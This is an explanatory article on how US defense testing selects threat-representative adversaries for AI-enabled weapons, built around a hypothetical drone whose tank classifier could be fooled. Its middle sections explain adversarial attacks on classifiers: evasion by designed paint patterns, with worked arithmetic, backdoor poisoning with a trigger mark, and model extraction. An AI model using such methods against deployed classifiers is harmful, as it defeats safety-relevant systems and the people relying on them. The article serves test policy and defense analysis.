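# Threat-representative adversary assumptions in defense testing of AI systems

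## What it means to test against a representative threat

Before an armed force buys a weapon or a military information system in quantity, it normally tests it against some version of the enemy. Testers can't use the real enemy or reproduce every possible one, so they choose a set of opposing weapons, tactics and skills, find stand-ins for them, and judge the system by how it performs against them. A stand-in is *threat-representative* when it resembles the expected enemy in the respects that matter to the result. AI makes the choice harder because an attacker who knows how an AI component works inside can sometimes defeat it with changes to its input that would hardly affect a person. Most public information about how testers choose comes from the United States, which publishes its rules more fully than other countries do. Most of the documents call its defense department the Department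 of Defense, though it has also used the name Department of War since 2025.

Suppose an army wants several thousand small reconnaissance drones, each with a camera and an image classifier, a program that gives a picture a label and a score. As the drone flies over an area, the classifier marks anything it labels as an armored vehicle, and a soldier passes the positions on. To test the system, the army has to decide who should try to hide from it.

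The adversary of a drone that uses a classifier to find tanks could be vehicle crews with ordinary camouflage nets. Nets are cheap, every army has them, and the testers can probably get some from stores. It could be crews who set out decoys of a kind already seen in war, such as inflatable tanks, and park the real ones in a barn. Or it could be a laboratory that has a copy of the classifier, taken from a crashed drone or a stolen file, and spends some weeks designing a pattern to paint on a tank's hull so that the classifier labels it a hay wagon. The drone might do well against the nets and tolerably against the decoys, but find none of the tanks painted with the laboratory's pattern. A test with only nets and decoys would accurately show how the drone performs against those two adversaries, but would give a badly wrong impression of the drone overall.

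### The tests, and the office that approves them

Contractors and government testers run developmental tests while engineers are still working on the design, to find faults and check technical requirements. For example, they might check whether a classifier identifies nine in ten tanks at two kilometers, and whether it still does so over snow. Under the Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a senior official for research and engineering approves the test strategy for some of the largest programs. The instruction has governed the two later kinds of test, operational and live fire, since December 2024.

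An operational test comes closer to war. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". Each military department has an independent operational test agency, which reports directly to the head of the service. Ordinary soldiers fly the drone, and the manufacturer's staff take part only where they would do the same job in a real deployment. The agency judges whether a unit equipped with the drone can carry out its mission, not whether the classifier gets its labels right. The laboratory's pattern might fool the classifier completely, and the unit might still find the tanks because a soldier was watching the video. If the unit has come to rely on the labels, it might miss the tanks.

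Congress made the Pentagon's test office responsible for live fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The live fire section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the body of law on the armed forces, still describes the testing as firing munitions "likely to be encountered in combat" at a system loaded as it would be for battle. The section covers systems with features that protect their users, so it would apply to a drone with nobody aboard only if the secretary of defense designated the drone. The 2024 instruction extends live fire testing to cyberattack, jamming, lasers and other non-kinetic threats, and to systems that matter to operations, crewed or not. Test organizations named by the program manager carry out the testing.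 The secretary can waive full-scale testing as unreasonably expensive and impractical, but has to certify this to Congress and explain what will replace it.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office, or DOT&E) oversees both operational and live fire testing. Congress created it in 1983 after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed tests, according to a letter from two members of Congress to the secretary (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Its main power is to approve test plans. Under the operational testing section of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, no operational test of a major program may start until the director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. After testing, the director reports to the secretary and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results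 confirm that the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. The department may not decide to go beyond a small first production run until the congressional committees have that report.

So the director can object to a badly chosen enemy when the plan arrives and when judging whether the test was adequate. The Department of Defense instruction also requires planners to list the threats a test will use, the test's limitations, and how those limitations will probably affect the evaluation. If the drone's testers leave out the laboratory, a careful plan would record the omission as a limitation.

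All this applies in full only to programs on the office's oversight list. Programs are listed because of their cost, congressional or departmental interest, or a critical capability they provide, so a cheap drone might not qualify. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, put the list at 173 programs in 2025 and found that a reorganization that year had cut the office's capacity to oversee them. Senator Warren's office, drawing on the audit, says authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and listed programs from 265 to 173. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says the list went from 251 to 152, so the counts vary by source and date. Some of the remaining staff told the GAO auditors that they now had programs in areas where they lacked expertise, which would make it harder to tell a program manager that a test plan needs a machine-learning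 laboratory.

Outsiders have also lost an easy way to check. On July 30, 2026, the office took down the links to 25 years of its annual reports, though POGO, the same watchdog group, could still reach the files on August 17 and has posted copies. According to Defense News, an official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US military vulnerabilities from the reports. Whether or not this justifies withholding reports that the law requires the department to publish, it describes an enemy who studies the recorded weaknesses of particular US systems and works from them. The laboratory in the drone example does the same thing with better documents.

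### Representative, realistic, worst case, most likely

The 2024 instruction has no glossary entry for "threat-representative". The nearest is "operationally representative", which covers a threat that the system "may use or encounter in real-world operations". Initial operational testing has to include threats that the system is "expected to encounter", and live fire testing has to include those "likely to be encountered". These are three different standards, and "may" is the lowest. The laboratory easily meets that one. Deciding whether to expect it during the drone's years in service requires a judgment about a foreign country's engineers, and few people would call it likely on the day the first drone flies.

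DOT&E's *Threat Representation*, older guidance from the operational test office, directs planners to review what the intelligence agencies expect the system to face, then make a preliminary appraisal of which threats, and which of their attributes, would probably affect its performance most. The phrase "in the respects that matter" comes from this step. For a camouflage net, what matters is how it looks to the drone's camera, not how it is knotted. For a decoy, it is the outline, perhaps the heat, and how the crews place it. An earlier rule for testing US munitions follows the same logic. *Operational Testing*, a reference page from the Defense Acquisition University, quotes the rule as requiring a target "representative of the class of systems that includes the threat", under conditions realistic enough to show the effect the weapon should have.

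To represent the laboratory, a test needs paint designed against *this* classifier, rather than paint that merely looks the same. If testers took a pattern from a published experiment on some other classifier, printed it carefully and stuck it on a tank, it would look like the laboratory's product but might represent almost nothing about the laboratory. Testers would need to reproduce the staff's knowledge, their computing time and the number of attempts they get.

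Three neighboring ideas are easy to confuse with this one.

*Realistic* describes the whole test setting, including the weather, tired operators, radio traffic, and a commander who wants an immediate answer. A test can be realistic in all these ways and still use an unrepresentative threat. A test can also use a representative threat with little realism. For example, photographing the laboratory's painted hull on a quiet range with no soldiers present would be a respectable developmental test but a poor operational one.

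The *worst case* is the most damaging enemy the rules of the exercise allow. If the rules don't limit what the attacker knows or can do, the worst case for the drone is someone who rewrites its software in flight, which no drone survives. A worst-case test can show where the system breaks, but it supports a claim about combat only if there is some reason to think a real enemy could do what the test attacker does.

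Testing only against the most likely threat is riskier than it sounds. Camouflage nets are surely the most likely countermeasure a drone will meet in its first month, but a test that used only nets would still be a bad one. The most likely threat may also change after the army fields the drone. If the drone sees through nets, crews will stop trusting them and try something else.

A program should still test against attacks that its engineers never planned for. For satellites and other space systems, the older guidance states that a system's lack of any defense against a threat "does not justify exclusion of that threat from the test environment". That sentence covers only space systems, but the reasoning seems to apply to other systems too.

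### Why a designed pattern can beat a classifier

The way engineers make an image classifier helps explain why the laboratory differs in kind from the people with nets. The engineers start with a large collection of correctly labeled pictures. To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers, one or more per pixel. The classifier is a long calculation on those numbers, with adjustable values called parameters, often many millions of them. A training program runs a batch of pictures through the classifier, measures how wrong the outputs are, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this thousands of times. Nobody specifies what a tank looks like, so training picks up whatever regularities separate the tank pictures from the others, including some that no person would notice or think relevant.

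An attacker with a copy of the model can run the same calculation the other way round, holding the parameters fixed and working out which small change to each pixel would increase the error.

A toy classifier shows how much more a designed change to an image can do than a random change of the same size. The classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and a total above zero means "tank". Brightness runs from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a certain picture of a tank scores +1. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, each shift subtracts 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Together the 10,000 shifts subtract 2, so the score drops to −1 and the classifier no longer labels the picture a tank. If the shifts are the same size but random in direction, most of them cancel, and they typically change the score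 by about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. The designed change has a hundred times the effect of the random one, though a person might struggle to tell the two altered pictures apart.

Real classifiers are far more complicated than one sum, but over small changes they often behave enough like one for the method to work, usually in many small steps. The laboratory's job is also harder than the toy example suggests, because it can repaint a hull but can't change every pixel in the drone's camera image, and the pattern has to work at different distances and angles, in poor light and under mud. Its staff would therefore make larger changes over a smaller area and search for a pattern that succeeds on average across many simulated views. Such patterns can fail outdoors. But rain, dust and nets are closer to the random shifts than to the designed ones, because nobody chose them with the classifier's parameters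 in mind, so a good record against them is only weak evidence that the classifier would withstand the laboratory's patterns.

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker changes the inputs to a classifier that is already trained and in use. The attacker may know the model's parameters (a white-box attack) or only be able to submit images and see the outputs (a black-box attack). In either case, the attacker may also target whatever defense the builders have added (an adaptive attack).

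In a *poisoning* attack, the enemy tampers with the training data instead. Suppose the drone's contractor gathers labeled pictures from public websites, and someone has seeded those sites with pictures of tanks that bear a small white triangle and the label "truck". The finished classifier may work well until enemy crews start painting white triangles on their tanks. Testers can easily miss this attack because it is over before the drone reaches the range. An opposing force with excellent nets, decoys and jammers would never trigger the error. Someone has to examine the data, or train a second classifier on deliberately poisoned data and see whether anyone notices. The 2024 instruction does at least have the test team advise the program manager on access to an AI system's algorithms, data and models.

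In an *extraction* attack, the attacker feeds a model many inputs, records the outputs, and uses them to train a copy or to recover something about the original training data. An attacker has few chances to do this with a drone that reports only to its own operator, but many after capturing one that still runs. The laboratory can then practice on the copy, since a pattern that defeats a good copy will often defeat the original too.

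### The question for the drone's testers

Which enemy capabilities must be in the test, who decides, and on what evidence?

Formally, several offices share the decision about the drone. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the program manager brings intelligence priorities into the test strategy, with a focus on "emerging or future projected threats", and must ensure that stand-ins are ready early. An advisory working group includes the intelligence agencies, the drone's users and, where appropriate, AI specialists. The operational test agency writes the plan for each test event, and the operational test office approves it if the drone is on the list. Most of the evidence comes from intelligence, chiefly a threat report that an intelligence authority has approved for this purpose.

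Defense testing handles threats that rely on physical equipment well. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes how a joint unit of the operational test office and the Defense Intelligence Agency worked in fiscal 2025 on the coming test of a self-driving Army transport vehicle. A partner center established that it could imitate an enemy using lasers to degrade the vehicle's lidar, the sensor that measures distance with light. This is a real attack on an autonomous machine and worth testing. Analysts can compare the imitation with the enemy's laser by measurable properties such as power and wavelength.

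Testers can't compare the laboratory's pattern with an original until somebody has designed one, and that requires a classifier to design it against. An intelligence analyst might learn that a foreign institute employs people who could do this work, or that it has bought the computers. To represent that institute in the drone's test, the testers would have to design the pattern themselves, after deciding how much of the classifier to assume the institute has seen and how many weeks to give it.

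## How an intelligence assessment becomes a test condition

The drone's testers would get most of their intelligence on its possible enemies from the threat report, formally the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), optional guidance for program managers, defines it as the authoritative threat assessment for a specific program. Major acquisitions and programs on the operational test office's oversight list each need their own threat report.

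### The threat report

An intelligence analyst who works for the program files a request in the agencies' online system. A steering group from the program office, the test community and the intelligence side then meets to identify the program's key performance requirements, its critical components and the threats that seem relevant. This meeting is probably the best chance to get the laboratory considered. If the group counts the classifier as a critical component, the people writing the report have a reason to ask who might attack it, but if the group lists only the airframe, the battery and the radio link, they will write about guns and jammers.

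One of the military services' intelligence centers writes the report. It draws on threat modules that the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps in an online library, and explains how each module applies to the program. Modules save a lot of repeated work, since many programs face the same missiles and jammers. They are less useful for threats developed in a laboratory, such as a pattern designed against one classifier. A module could cover a country's machine-learning research in general, but the pattern threatens only one program, so somebody would have to write that part from scratch.

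The Defense Intelligence Agency validates the threat reports for the largest programs that the department oversees centrally, and the service validates the rest. According to AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) Report*, a reference page last updated in 2021, the official who decides whether a program may move to its next stage can waive the report. For a program on the oversight list, the operational test office must also agree. A single official could therefore waive the threat report for a cheap drone that isn't on the list.

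Some programs have no formal intelligence assessment because the intelligence centers have no time to write one. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that demand for intelligence exceeds what the centers can produce. It suggests that a program's own analysts write a tailored, unvalidated assessment instead, using finished intelligence, unfinished intelligence and open sources. Such an informal assessment might be more likely to mention the laboratory, because an analyst could start from published research on fooling classifiers.

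The threat report replaced the System Threat Assessment Report, which served much the same purpose. AcqNotes' *Intelligence & Security* describes the older report as a statutory requirement that assessed an adversary's ability to neutralize or degrade a system under development. The newer report is required by department regulations. DOT&E's older guidance on threat representation refers test planners to other intelligence documents for details that the System Threat Assessment Reports didn't contain.

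Neither the guidebook nor the Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), the instruction that governs this work, sets how often a threat report must be updated. The Defense Intelligence Agency's own rules on the subject may set an interval, but they are on a classified network.

Between updates, the main warning is the *critical intelligence parameter*, a level of foreign capability at which the US system may no longer be able to do its job. Intelligence centers watch for an enemy crossing that level, and if one does, the program manager must convene a board to consider changes. The Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025) directs its centers to monitor these parameters continuously, but only as resources allow. Its examples include radar cross-section, armor thickness and acoustic characteristics. For the drone, a sensible parameter might be an enemy's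 ability to halve the classifier's detection rate with paint. Intelligence agencies would struggle to detect this ability, because the institute could develop it entirely indoors using a stolen copy of the classifier.

The threat report also affects how engineers build the system. Another Department of Defense instruction treats a program's cybersecurity controls as a response to specific threats in the program's threat report or an equivalent. If the report omits the laboratory, the contractor may have no instruction to defend against it, and the testers may have no prompt to imitate it.

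### Choosing threats for the test

The planners then select threats for the test master plan, which covers testing over the life of the program and guides the plans for individual test events. In the Air Force, the program's intelligence analysts select these threats with the chief developmental tester and the intelligence staff of the operational test agency.

DOT&E has published an example entry for a fictional naval weapon called Sea Shark. It starts from a threat assessment validated by the Defense Intelligence Agency and lists the five threats of most interest: anti-ship cruise missiles, infrared or laser-guided rockets and munitions, fighters and bombers, GPS jammers, and "cyber security exploitation". A planner can look up a particular missile and request a test target that flies like it. The cyber entry could mean anything from a guessed password to a year of access to the contractor's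 network, so the cyber test planner has to decide what it means. An entry such as "attacks on the image classifier" in the drone's master plan would be just as vague.

The Army partly closes this gap with a threat test support package, which is written for a single test. According to the guidebook, the package describes the threat the test should portray and gives specific guidance on targets and countermeasures.

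The *technology targeting risk assessment* would be useful to test planners but doesn't seem to reach them. Counterintelligence staff write it to estimate, country by country, the risk to a program's critical information. For the drone, it might include an estimate of how likely the institute is to get hold of the classifier. But a matrix in the guidebook, which matches intelligence products to the program documents they support, lists the assessment as an input to the program protection plan and not to the test master plan. So the people guarding the design may have thought carefully about who might steal it, but the test planners don't have to consider what a thief would do next. The guidebook is only advice, though, and a good planner could ask to see the assessment anyway.

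### Latest knowledge, expected threats

The policy section of the Department of Defense's 2024 test instruction requires planners to use "the latest Intelligence Community knowledge". It also requires the test environment to include the full spectrum of threats, as applicable, "within the program's expected life cycle".

The knowledge requirement excludes outdated threats. If the drone's threat report dates from 2024 and the agencies have since learned that enemy crews use heated decoys, the testers can't cite the report as a reason to leave the decoys out. But intelligence is mostly knowledge about foreign countries, and the drone's contractor may know more than any intelligence center about how a designed pattern can fool a classifier. Planners can use what the contractor knows, but the requirement doesn't oblige them to.

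Another paragraph requires planners to use the latest advances in science and technology to judge effectiveness and survivability. Its examples are mostly statistics, modeling and data tools, so it is weak support for requiring testers to try the latest published attacks.

The life-cycle requirement appears twice, with the word "expected" in different places. In the policy section, it describes the life cycle, so a literal reading requires testing against any threat that appears while the drone is in service, even one nobody foresaw. In the paragraph on operational testing, it describes the threats, which must be those "expected within the program's life cycle". Only the second wording is workable, because nobody can test against a threat that no one has thought of, but it lets whoever forecasts the threats decide which ones the test must include. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* summarizes the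 policy more broadly, as testing against the "full domain" of kinetic and non-kinetic threats.

The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction on acquisition intelligence requires planners to focus on the emerging or projected threat, up to at least ten years after the first unit can use the system. If the first drone unit is ready in 2029, planners must look ahead to at least 2039. A Department of the Air Force instruction for the Space Force has analysts assess the threat both at that first date and through the expected life cycle. Yet the 2020 instruction also requires that anything representing the threat in an operational test be validated and accredited to ensure that it accurately portrays a threat system. For a jammer whose power grows a little each year, testers can meet both requirements by turning up the power. It is much harder to accurately portray a threat that won't exist until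 several years after the test.

The 2024 instruction's list of threats includes "artificial intelligence (AI)-based threats", which most naturally means enemy equipment that uses AI, such as a jammer that learns. The laboratory's staff needed machine learning to design the paint on their tank, but the tank itself contains no AI. It could still be included in the test under the same item, because that item also covers other operationally relevant threats. The instruction leaves the testing of AI-enabled systems to a separate manual.

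After a system is fielded, testers can hold follow-on tests against new threats, and the 2024 instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems. These tests would include the laboratory's pattern once someone had photographed it on a tank.

### Measuring a stand-in against the real thing

Once the planners have their list, someone has to supply surrogates, the equipment that will represent the threat in the test. Under DOT&E's guidance, each service validates a surrogate by comparing it with the actual threat, both technically and operationally, and should finish well before the test. "Validate" has a different meaning for threat reports, where an intelligence authority validates a document by approving its contents.

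The U.S. Navy's *Validation of Navy Threat Simulators, Targets and Digital Threat Models and Simulations* (2017) describes the procedure, though it was due to expire in 2022 unless the Navy extended or reissued it. The developer *verifies* the surrogate, which broadly means checking that it works as designed. The service *validates* it by comparing it with the threat. The operational test agency then *accredits* it by deciding that it is good enough for a particular use. For example, a target drone might match an enemy missile's speed and radar reflection but run much cooler. The agency could accredit it for testing a radar-guided defense but not for one that homes on heat.

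Someone independent of the developer leads the Navy's validation team, which includes intelligence and test specialists. The team must document how the surrogate differs from the approved threat data and explain how those differences might affect the test. When new intelligence changes the threat assessment, the Navy may have to amend the validation report or validate the surrogate again. Only threat data validated by or through naval intelligence may support a Navy program, so a published experiment on fooling classifiers would not qualify without that validation.

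The Federation of American Scientists' *The Threat Data Document* describes an older procedure. The analyst responsible for a foreign system filled in a table of its technical parameters, using estimates where data were missing, and added diagrams and plots. After the Defense Intelligence Agency approved the result, simulator builders worked from it.

Suppose the drone's testers need a copy of an enemy inflatable tank. The analyst's table gives its length, the height of the turret and the share of sunlight the fabric reflects, say 12 percent. The testers' copy has the right shape but reflects 20 percent. The testers should record the difference in the validation report and explain that the extra reflectance may make the copy easier to tell from painted steel, so the drone might do better against it than against the real decoy.

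The best source for such a table is the enemy's own equipment. Testers can use captured or purchased equipment directly, or engineers can take it apart and build surrogates from what they learn. DOT&E reports that in fiscal 2024 the joint threat resource group (TETRA), which helped with the lidar test, listed the 50 foreign items that testers most wanted. Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, anti-tank missiles and GPS jammers were in demand. When the real equipment is unavailable, TETRA supplies intelligence data on its characteristics, which engineers use to build a surrogate.

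Simulations need the same kind of check. DOT&E's *M&S for T&E Guidance* recommends using statistical tests to compare a simulation's output with live data. Where there are no live data, it advises testers to discuss limitations alongside the results.

### An attack that nobody has built

If the testers painted a tank with their own pattern and asked the service to validate it, the analyst would have no enemy pattern to enter in the table. Even with one, the analyst would have trouble choosing the rows. The size of the painted area and the reflectance of the paint are easy to measure, but they don't show how well the pattern fits the classifier's parameters, which change whenever the contractor retrains it. An enemy pattern captured in March might be a poor guide to the one the laboratory would paint in June.

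Some validation of laboratory work is still possible. The old threat tables allowed estimates, and engineers have long built surrogates of weapons they have never touched. The Department of the Air Force's 2025 instruction explicitly provides for "forecasting threats that do not exist yet", and calls it critically important in such cases that program offices can see how the analysts derived their forecast. It also allows the service's intelligence centers to partner with outside bodies to develop technical intelligence that the agencies can't supply, which the centers then validate.

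Analysts could use what they know of the institute's staff and computers to estimate how good a pattern it could design. The service could then compare the test team's ability with that estimate, instead of comparing painted patterns. But the published procedures mostly concern the measurable properties of weapons and sensors, so a validation team would have to work out for itself how to measure how closely two groups of engineers resemble each other.

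The program manager could also fairly object that the test team can get the classifier from the contractor and may be better at this work than the institute. If the drone fails, it may have failed against an enemy who doesn't exist, and the manager can truthfully say that nobody has validated the surrogate. That argument would be much harder to make if the test had used a captured missile.

The operational test office has final authority. It monitors validation and approves the use of every threat and surrogate through the test plan. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, testers can't count the results of a model or simulation toward the test's objectives until the responsible test organization has accredited it, unless the office's director waives the requirement. The director could therefore allow the use of a simulated laboratory that had never passed a full comparison, though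 the program would probably dispute the result.

### From the real threat down to a white card

DOT&E's guidance for satellites and other space systems ranks the ways of supplying a threat. Testers should use the actual threat system whenever possible. If they don't have it, the service should try to buy or develop one before the test. If that is impractical, against policy or too dangerous, testers should use a realistic, accredited surrogate or, if none is available, an accredited simulation. The last resort is a *white card*, with which testers declare that something has happened. Preferably, an opposing-force commander directs all of this according to a coherent plan, so that the system's operators face an enemy pursuing a goal.

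The ranking applies only to space systems, but the drone example can illustrate it. The real threat would be a tank painted by the institute, but nobody has one. A surrogate would be a tank that the test team painted with a pattern designed against the current classifier. For a simulation, the team could digitally insert the pattern into recorded video and run the classifier on it. The team could easily repeat this thousands of times, but the simulation would leave out some effects of mud and glare on the paint. With a white card, an umpire would tell the drone's operators that the classifier had missed three tanks.

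A white card can still be worth playing. It shows whether the soldiers notice that something is wrong and whether the unit can recover, but it reveals nothing about whether the pattern would have worked. (White cards that grant access to a network, common in cyber tests, have a somewhat different purpose.)

The ranking treats the enemy's own equipment as the standard and everything else as an approximation. This makes sense for a missile, because a US copy may differ from the original in important ways that nobody has noticed. It makes less sense for the painted tank, because a pattern that the test team has optimized against the real classifier is a real attack on that classifier. It remains uncertain whether the institute could have designed a pattern as good.

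### What the threat resource group did

The DOT&E report for fiscal 2024 and the DOT&E report for fiscal 2025 give a rough idea of the scale of TETRA's work.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis projects managed | 129 | 130 |
| New and emerging threats and targets improved for testing | over 50 | 77 |
| Threat validation efforts supported | 14 | 14 |
| New laboratory and electronic warfare emulators delivered | 32 | 21 |
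| New CHIMERA systems delivered, for remote administration of encryption equipment | 18 | 9 |

Both reports also list 10 radio-frequency threat models, 10 infrared or electro-optical ones, and more than 50 closed-loop models, which imitate enemy weapons and respond to what the tested system does. TETRA "finalized" this work in fiscal 2025, so some models may appear in both years' counts. The group's database describes more than 2,000 threat representations, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment, and about 3,380 threats, including missiles, torpedoes and tanks.

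Much of this work concerns equipment, and the closed-loop models show how far the method can go. A closed-loop emulator can respond to an aircraft's jamming as the real missile would. Its responses come from a model of a particular foreign design, though, and intelligence analysts can check that model against what they know. The laboratory, by contrast, would respond to a new classifier by inventing something.

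TETRA's AI projects come closer. In fiscal 2024 it managed 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare, some of which aimed to develop models of enemy systems that adapt. By the end of fiscal 2025 the projects had produced 19 reports, and TETRA collected them in a compendium for testers and intelligence staff. If an enemy radar or jammer learns during a fight, its next move can't be read from a table. But it learns from the signals it receives, while the laboratory works from a copy of its target.

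TETRA can also correct a threat report. In fiscal 2025 it reviewed the classified report for a program that DOT&E doesn't name, to update it for evolving cyber threats and address vulnerabilities introduced by machine learning, 5G and cloud computing. It also reviewed the report for the Missile Defense System, where enemy responses to the defense have long been a concern, and passed the operational test office's comments to the report's author. The first review is good evidence that a validated threat report can cover machine-learning vulnerabilities. The revised report is classified, so it isn't publicly known whether it mentions an attacker who has the model.

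### Continuous assessment, and the rules in 2026

A threat report is tied to an acquisition program, whose stages last years. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), requested by Congress, argues that rapidly growing enemy capabilities and new technologies are straining this arrangement. The board, a group of outside science advisers to the Pentagon, wants the department to move to continuous development, continuous testing and "continuous assessment of adversary capabilities". One of the report's nine sets of findings and recommendations is titled *Improving T&E Efficiency Using Continuous Threat Engineering and Assessment*.

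The board looked at hypersonic weapons, directed energy and AI as examples, and concluded that test methods have to mature in parallel with the technology. It also noted that people learn much about a system's performance after formal testing ends, and wants testing to extend into training and operations. This would improve testing of the drone. If the contractor retrains the classifier every few months, a threat assessment tied to the production decision will soon describe attacks on a version no longer in use. Continuous assessment would shorten the delay between an enemy's progress and the next test, but it would produce the laboratory's pattern only if "threat engineering" included having someone on the US side build it.

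The rules around the threat report changed in 2026, but the test instruction apparently didn't. On January 15, the department replaced the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, its process for deciding what new equipment must do, with a Joint Forces Requirement Process. That change could affect threat reports, because the Air Force's 2025 instruction relies on the old system's manual for monitoring critical intelligence parameters. On April 8, the department also amended its general instruction on acquisition. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still gives December 9, 2024 as the date of the instruction on operational and live fire testing.

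The department is also reorganizing the officials who buy weapons. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* describes preparations for new "Portfolio Acquisition Executives". The 2021 guidebook already allows one threat report to serve several programs with similar uses and timelines, and executives who manage whole portfolios might want to use that option. A shared report on small drones would have less room to cover the weaknesses of one drone's classifier.

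Programs on the oversight list still need their own threat report, but the list has become much shorter since 2025. If the waiver rule that AcqNotes described in 2021 still applies, a program that is removed from the list no longer needs the operational test office's consent to go without a threat report.

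## Observed, projected and reactive threats

A threat report can describe weapons and tactics an enemy already uses, others it will probably have in a few years, and changes it may make in response to the new US system. All of these can belong in a test, but some are much harder than others to find evidence for or to build a stand-in for.

An *observed* threat is one somebody has seen in combat, in an exercise, in a weapons test or among captured equipment. A *projected* threat is one analysts expect an enemy to have by some future date, usually because they know of a development program, a purchase or a trend that points that way. A *reactive* threat is a change the enemy makes in response to the US system. Army Regulation 381-11 (U.S. Army, 1986), on intelligence support for new weapons, defines reactive threats as changes that "might reasonably be expected" in hostile doctrine, strategy,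 tactics, force levels and weapons "as a result of the development and deployment of the U.S. system". Its glossary does not define the other two terms, which keep their ordinary meanings.

### The definitions applied to the drone

An ordinary camouflage net that enemy crews used last summer is an observed threat to the drone. If intelligence agencies also expect the enemy to receive nets in five years that hide a tank's heat as well as its outline, those nets are a projected threat. The enemy wants them because many armies have thermal cameras, and would buy them even if the drone did not exist. The laboratory's painted pattern is a reactive threat, because without the drone there would be no classifier to design it against.

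The labels can overlap because they cover both whether anyone has seen the threat and whether the US system caused it.

| Case | Has anyone seen it? | Did the drone cause it? | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary net in use last summer | Yes | No | Observed |
| Heat-hiding net expected in five years | No | No | Projected |
| The same net, ordered early because of the drone | No | Partly | Projected and reactive |
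| Pattern designed against the drone's classifier | No | Yes | Reactive |
| The same pattern, photographed on a tank | Yes | Yes | Observed and reactive |

To decide whether a threat is reactive, an analyst has to ask what the enemy would do if the army canceled the drone, which is often hard to know. An enemy that orders its nets two years early may have heard about the drone, or may just have had money left at the end of the budget year. The cause matters to testers because if the contractor retrains the classifier, the laboratory will start work on a new pattern, while the nets will stay as they are.

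A reaction can also begin before the army has any drones, since the Army's definition covers development as well as deployment. The enemy's defense ministry might read about the contract in a trade magazine and give the institute some money. The institute's staff couldn't yet attack the drone's classifier, but they could practice on published classifiers.

Analysts can assess the institute's ability to design patterns separately from any particular pattern. They have observed the ability if the institute's staff have published papers on fooling classifiers, and they can project it if the institute is hiring people and buying computers. So even if an analyst correctly reports that nobody has observed an attack on the drone's classifier, a test planner could still be wrong to conclude that there is no evidence for one.

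### What analysts had to write about enemy responses

In 1986, Army analysts had to include a section on reactive threats in the System Threat Assessment Report, the predecessor of today's threat report. This section covered the reactions that a US system's development and deployment would probably provoke. The other three main sections described the system, the environment it would operate in, and the specific threats to it.

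The U.S. Army required the section on reactions to project at least the changes in enemy doctrine, strategy, tactics and force levels, as well as new or modified enemy systems and where they would probably appear. Analysts then had to assess how these would work together. Even the short documents that justified new equipment, with only two or three paragraphs on the threat, had to include the enemy's probable reaction to that equipment.

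The analysts described the specific threats at two dates, when the first unit could use the system and ten years later. They also had to consider developments up to the end of the system's life. The section on reactions had no dates of its own, but the executive summary covered reactions that might affect decisions about the program, from first use through the expected operational lifetime. For the drone, this might mean describing the threat in 2029 and 2039 and saying something about later years. The regulation allowed for less detail and certainty further into the future.

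Under the Army regulation in force in 1986, analysts had to describe "plausible hostile developments" and not simply present "mirror image projections", which assume that the enemy will do whatever the United States would. The same caution applies to having a US machine-learning team play the institute. The regulation allowed some speculation about the distant future if analysts gave their reasons and their projections followed reasonably from accepted data. A study could also include a *threat excursion*, a departure from the approved intelligence, if the Army's intelligence staff approved it and the study labeled it conspicuously. An Army study could have included the laboratory as a threat excursion without presenting it as an established fact.

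The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Support to Capability Development* (2007), a later edition of the same regulation, no longer has the separate section. The section on threats specific to a system instead covers "possible adversary responses to its development or deployment", with a note that these were "previously known as reactive threats". The format applied to every such report any part of the department sent to the Defense Intelligence Agency for validation. "Possible" responses are a wider class than reasonably expected ones, so analysts formally had more to consider. But they no longer had a list of minimum contents, and analysts can more easily neglect a phrase in the middle of a section than a section with its own heading.

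The 2007 format also added a section on emergent technologies, meaning those "not yet projected to be weaponized" that could harm the US system and were the subject of significant research abroad. Research on fooling image classifiers fits this description well, so an analyst could include it without evidence that any army had tried it on a tank. The report had to cover threats to at least ten years past the date of first use and identify both the most likely and the most stressing ones, with the analysts' confidence in them. The Army expected an update every two years.

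Another part of the 2007 regulation let the enemy in a test react to a limited extent. After each operational test, the Army had to record what it had learned about the threat and assess how the next test should portray it. If the drone saw through every net in the first test, the crews could use decoys instead in the second.

### Whether the current threat report still asks

The public evidence doesn't settle whether the threat report must cover enemy responses to the US system. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019), an audit of how the Missile Defense Agency uses intelligence, lists the contents of the current report: an adversary country's strategy and tactics, its current and projected forces, the performance of its weapons, technology trends, and proliferation. Enemy responses are not on the list, though an analyst could discuss them under tactics or trends. The detailed rules for the report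 are on a classified network and may still require them. The Army's regulation has changed too, since GlobalSpec, a catalog of technical standards, lists an edition dated January 30, 2019.

The current report looks further ahead than its predecessor. According to GAO, the intelligence agencies planned about 300 threat modules with 20-year projections, partly to make reports more predictive and less historical. But these shared modules are still better suited to covering heat-hiding nets than how the enemy would respond to a particular drone.

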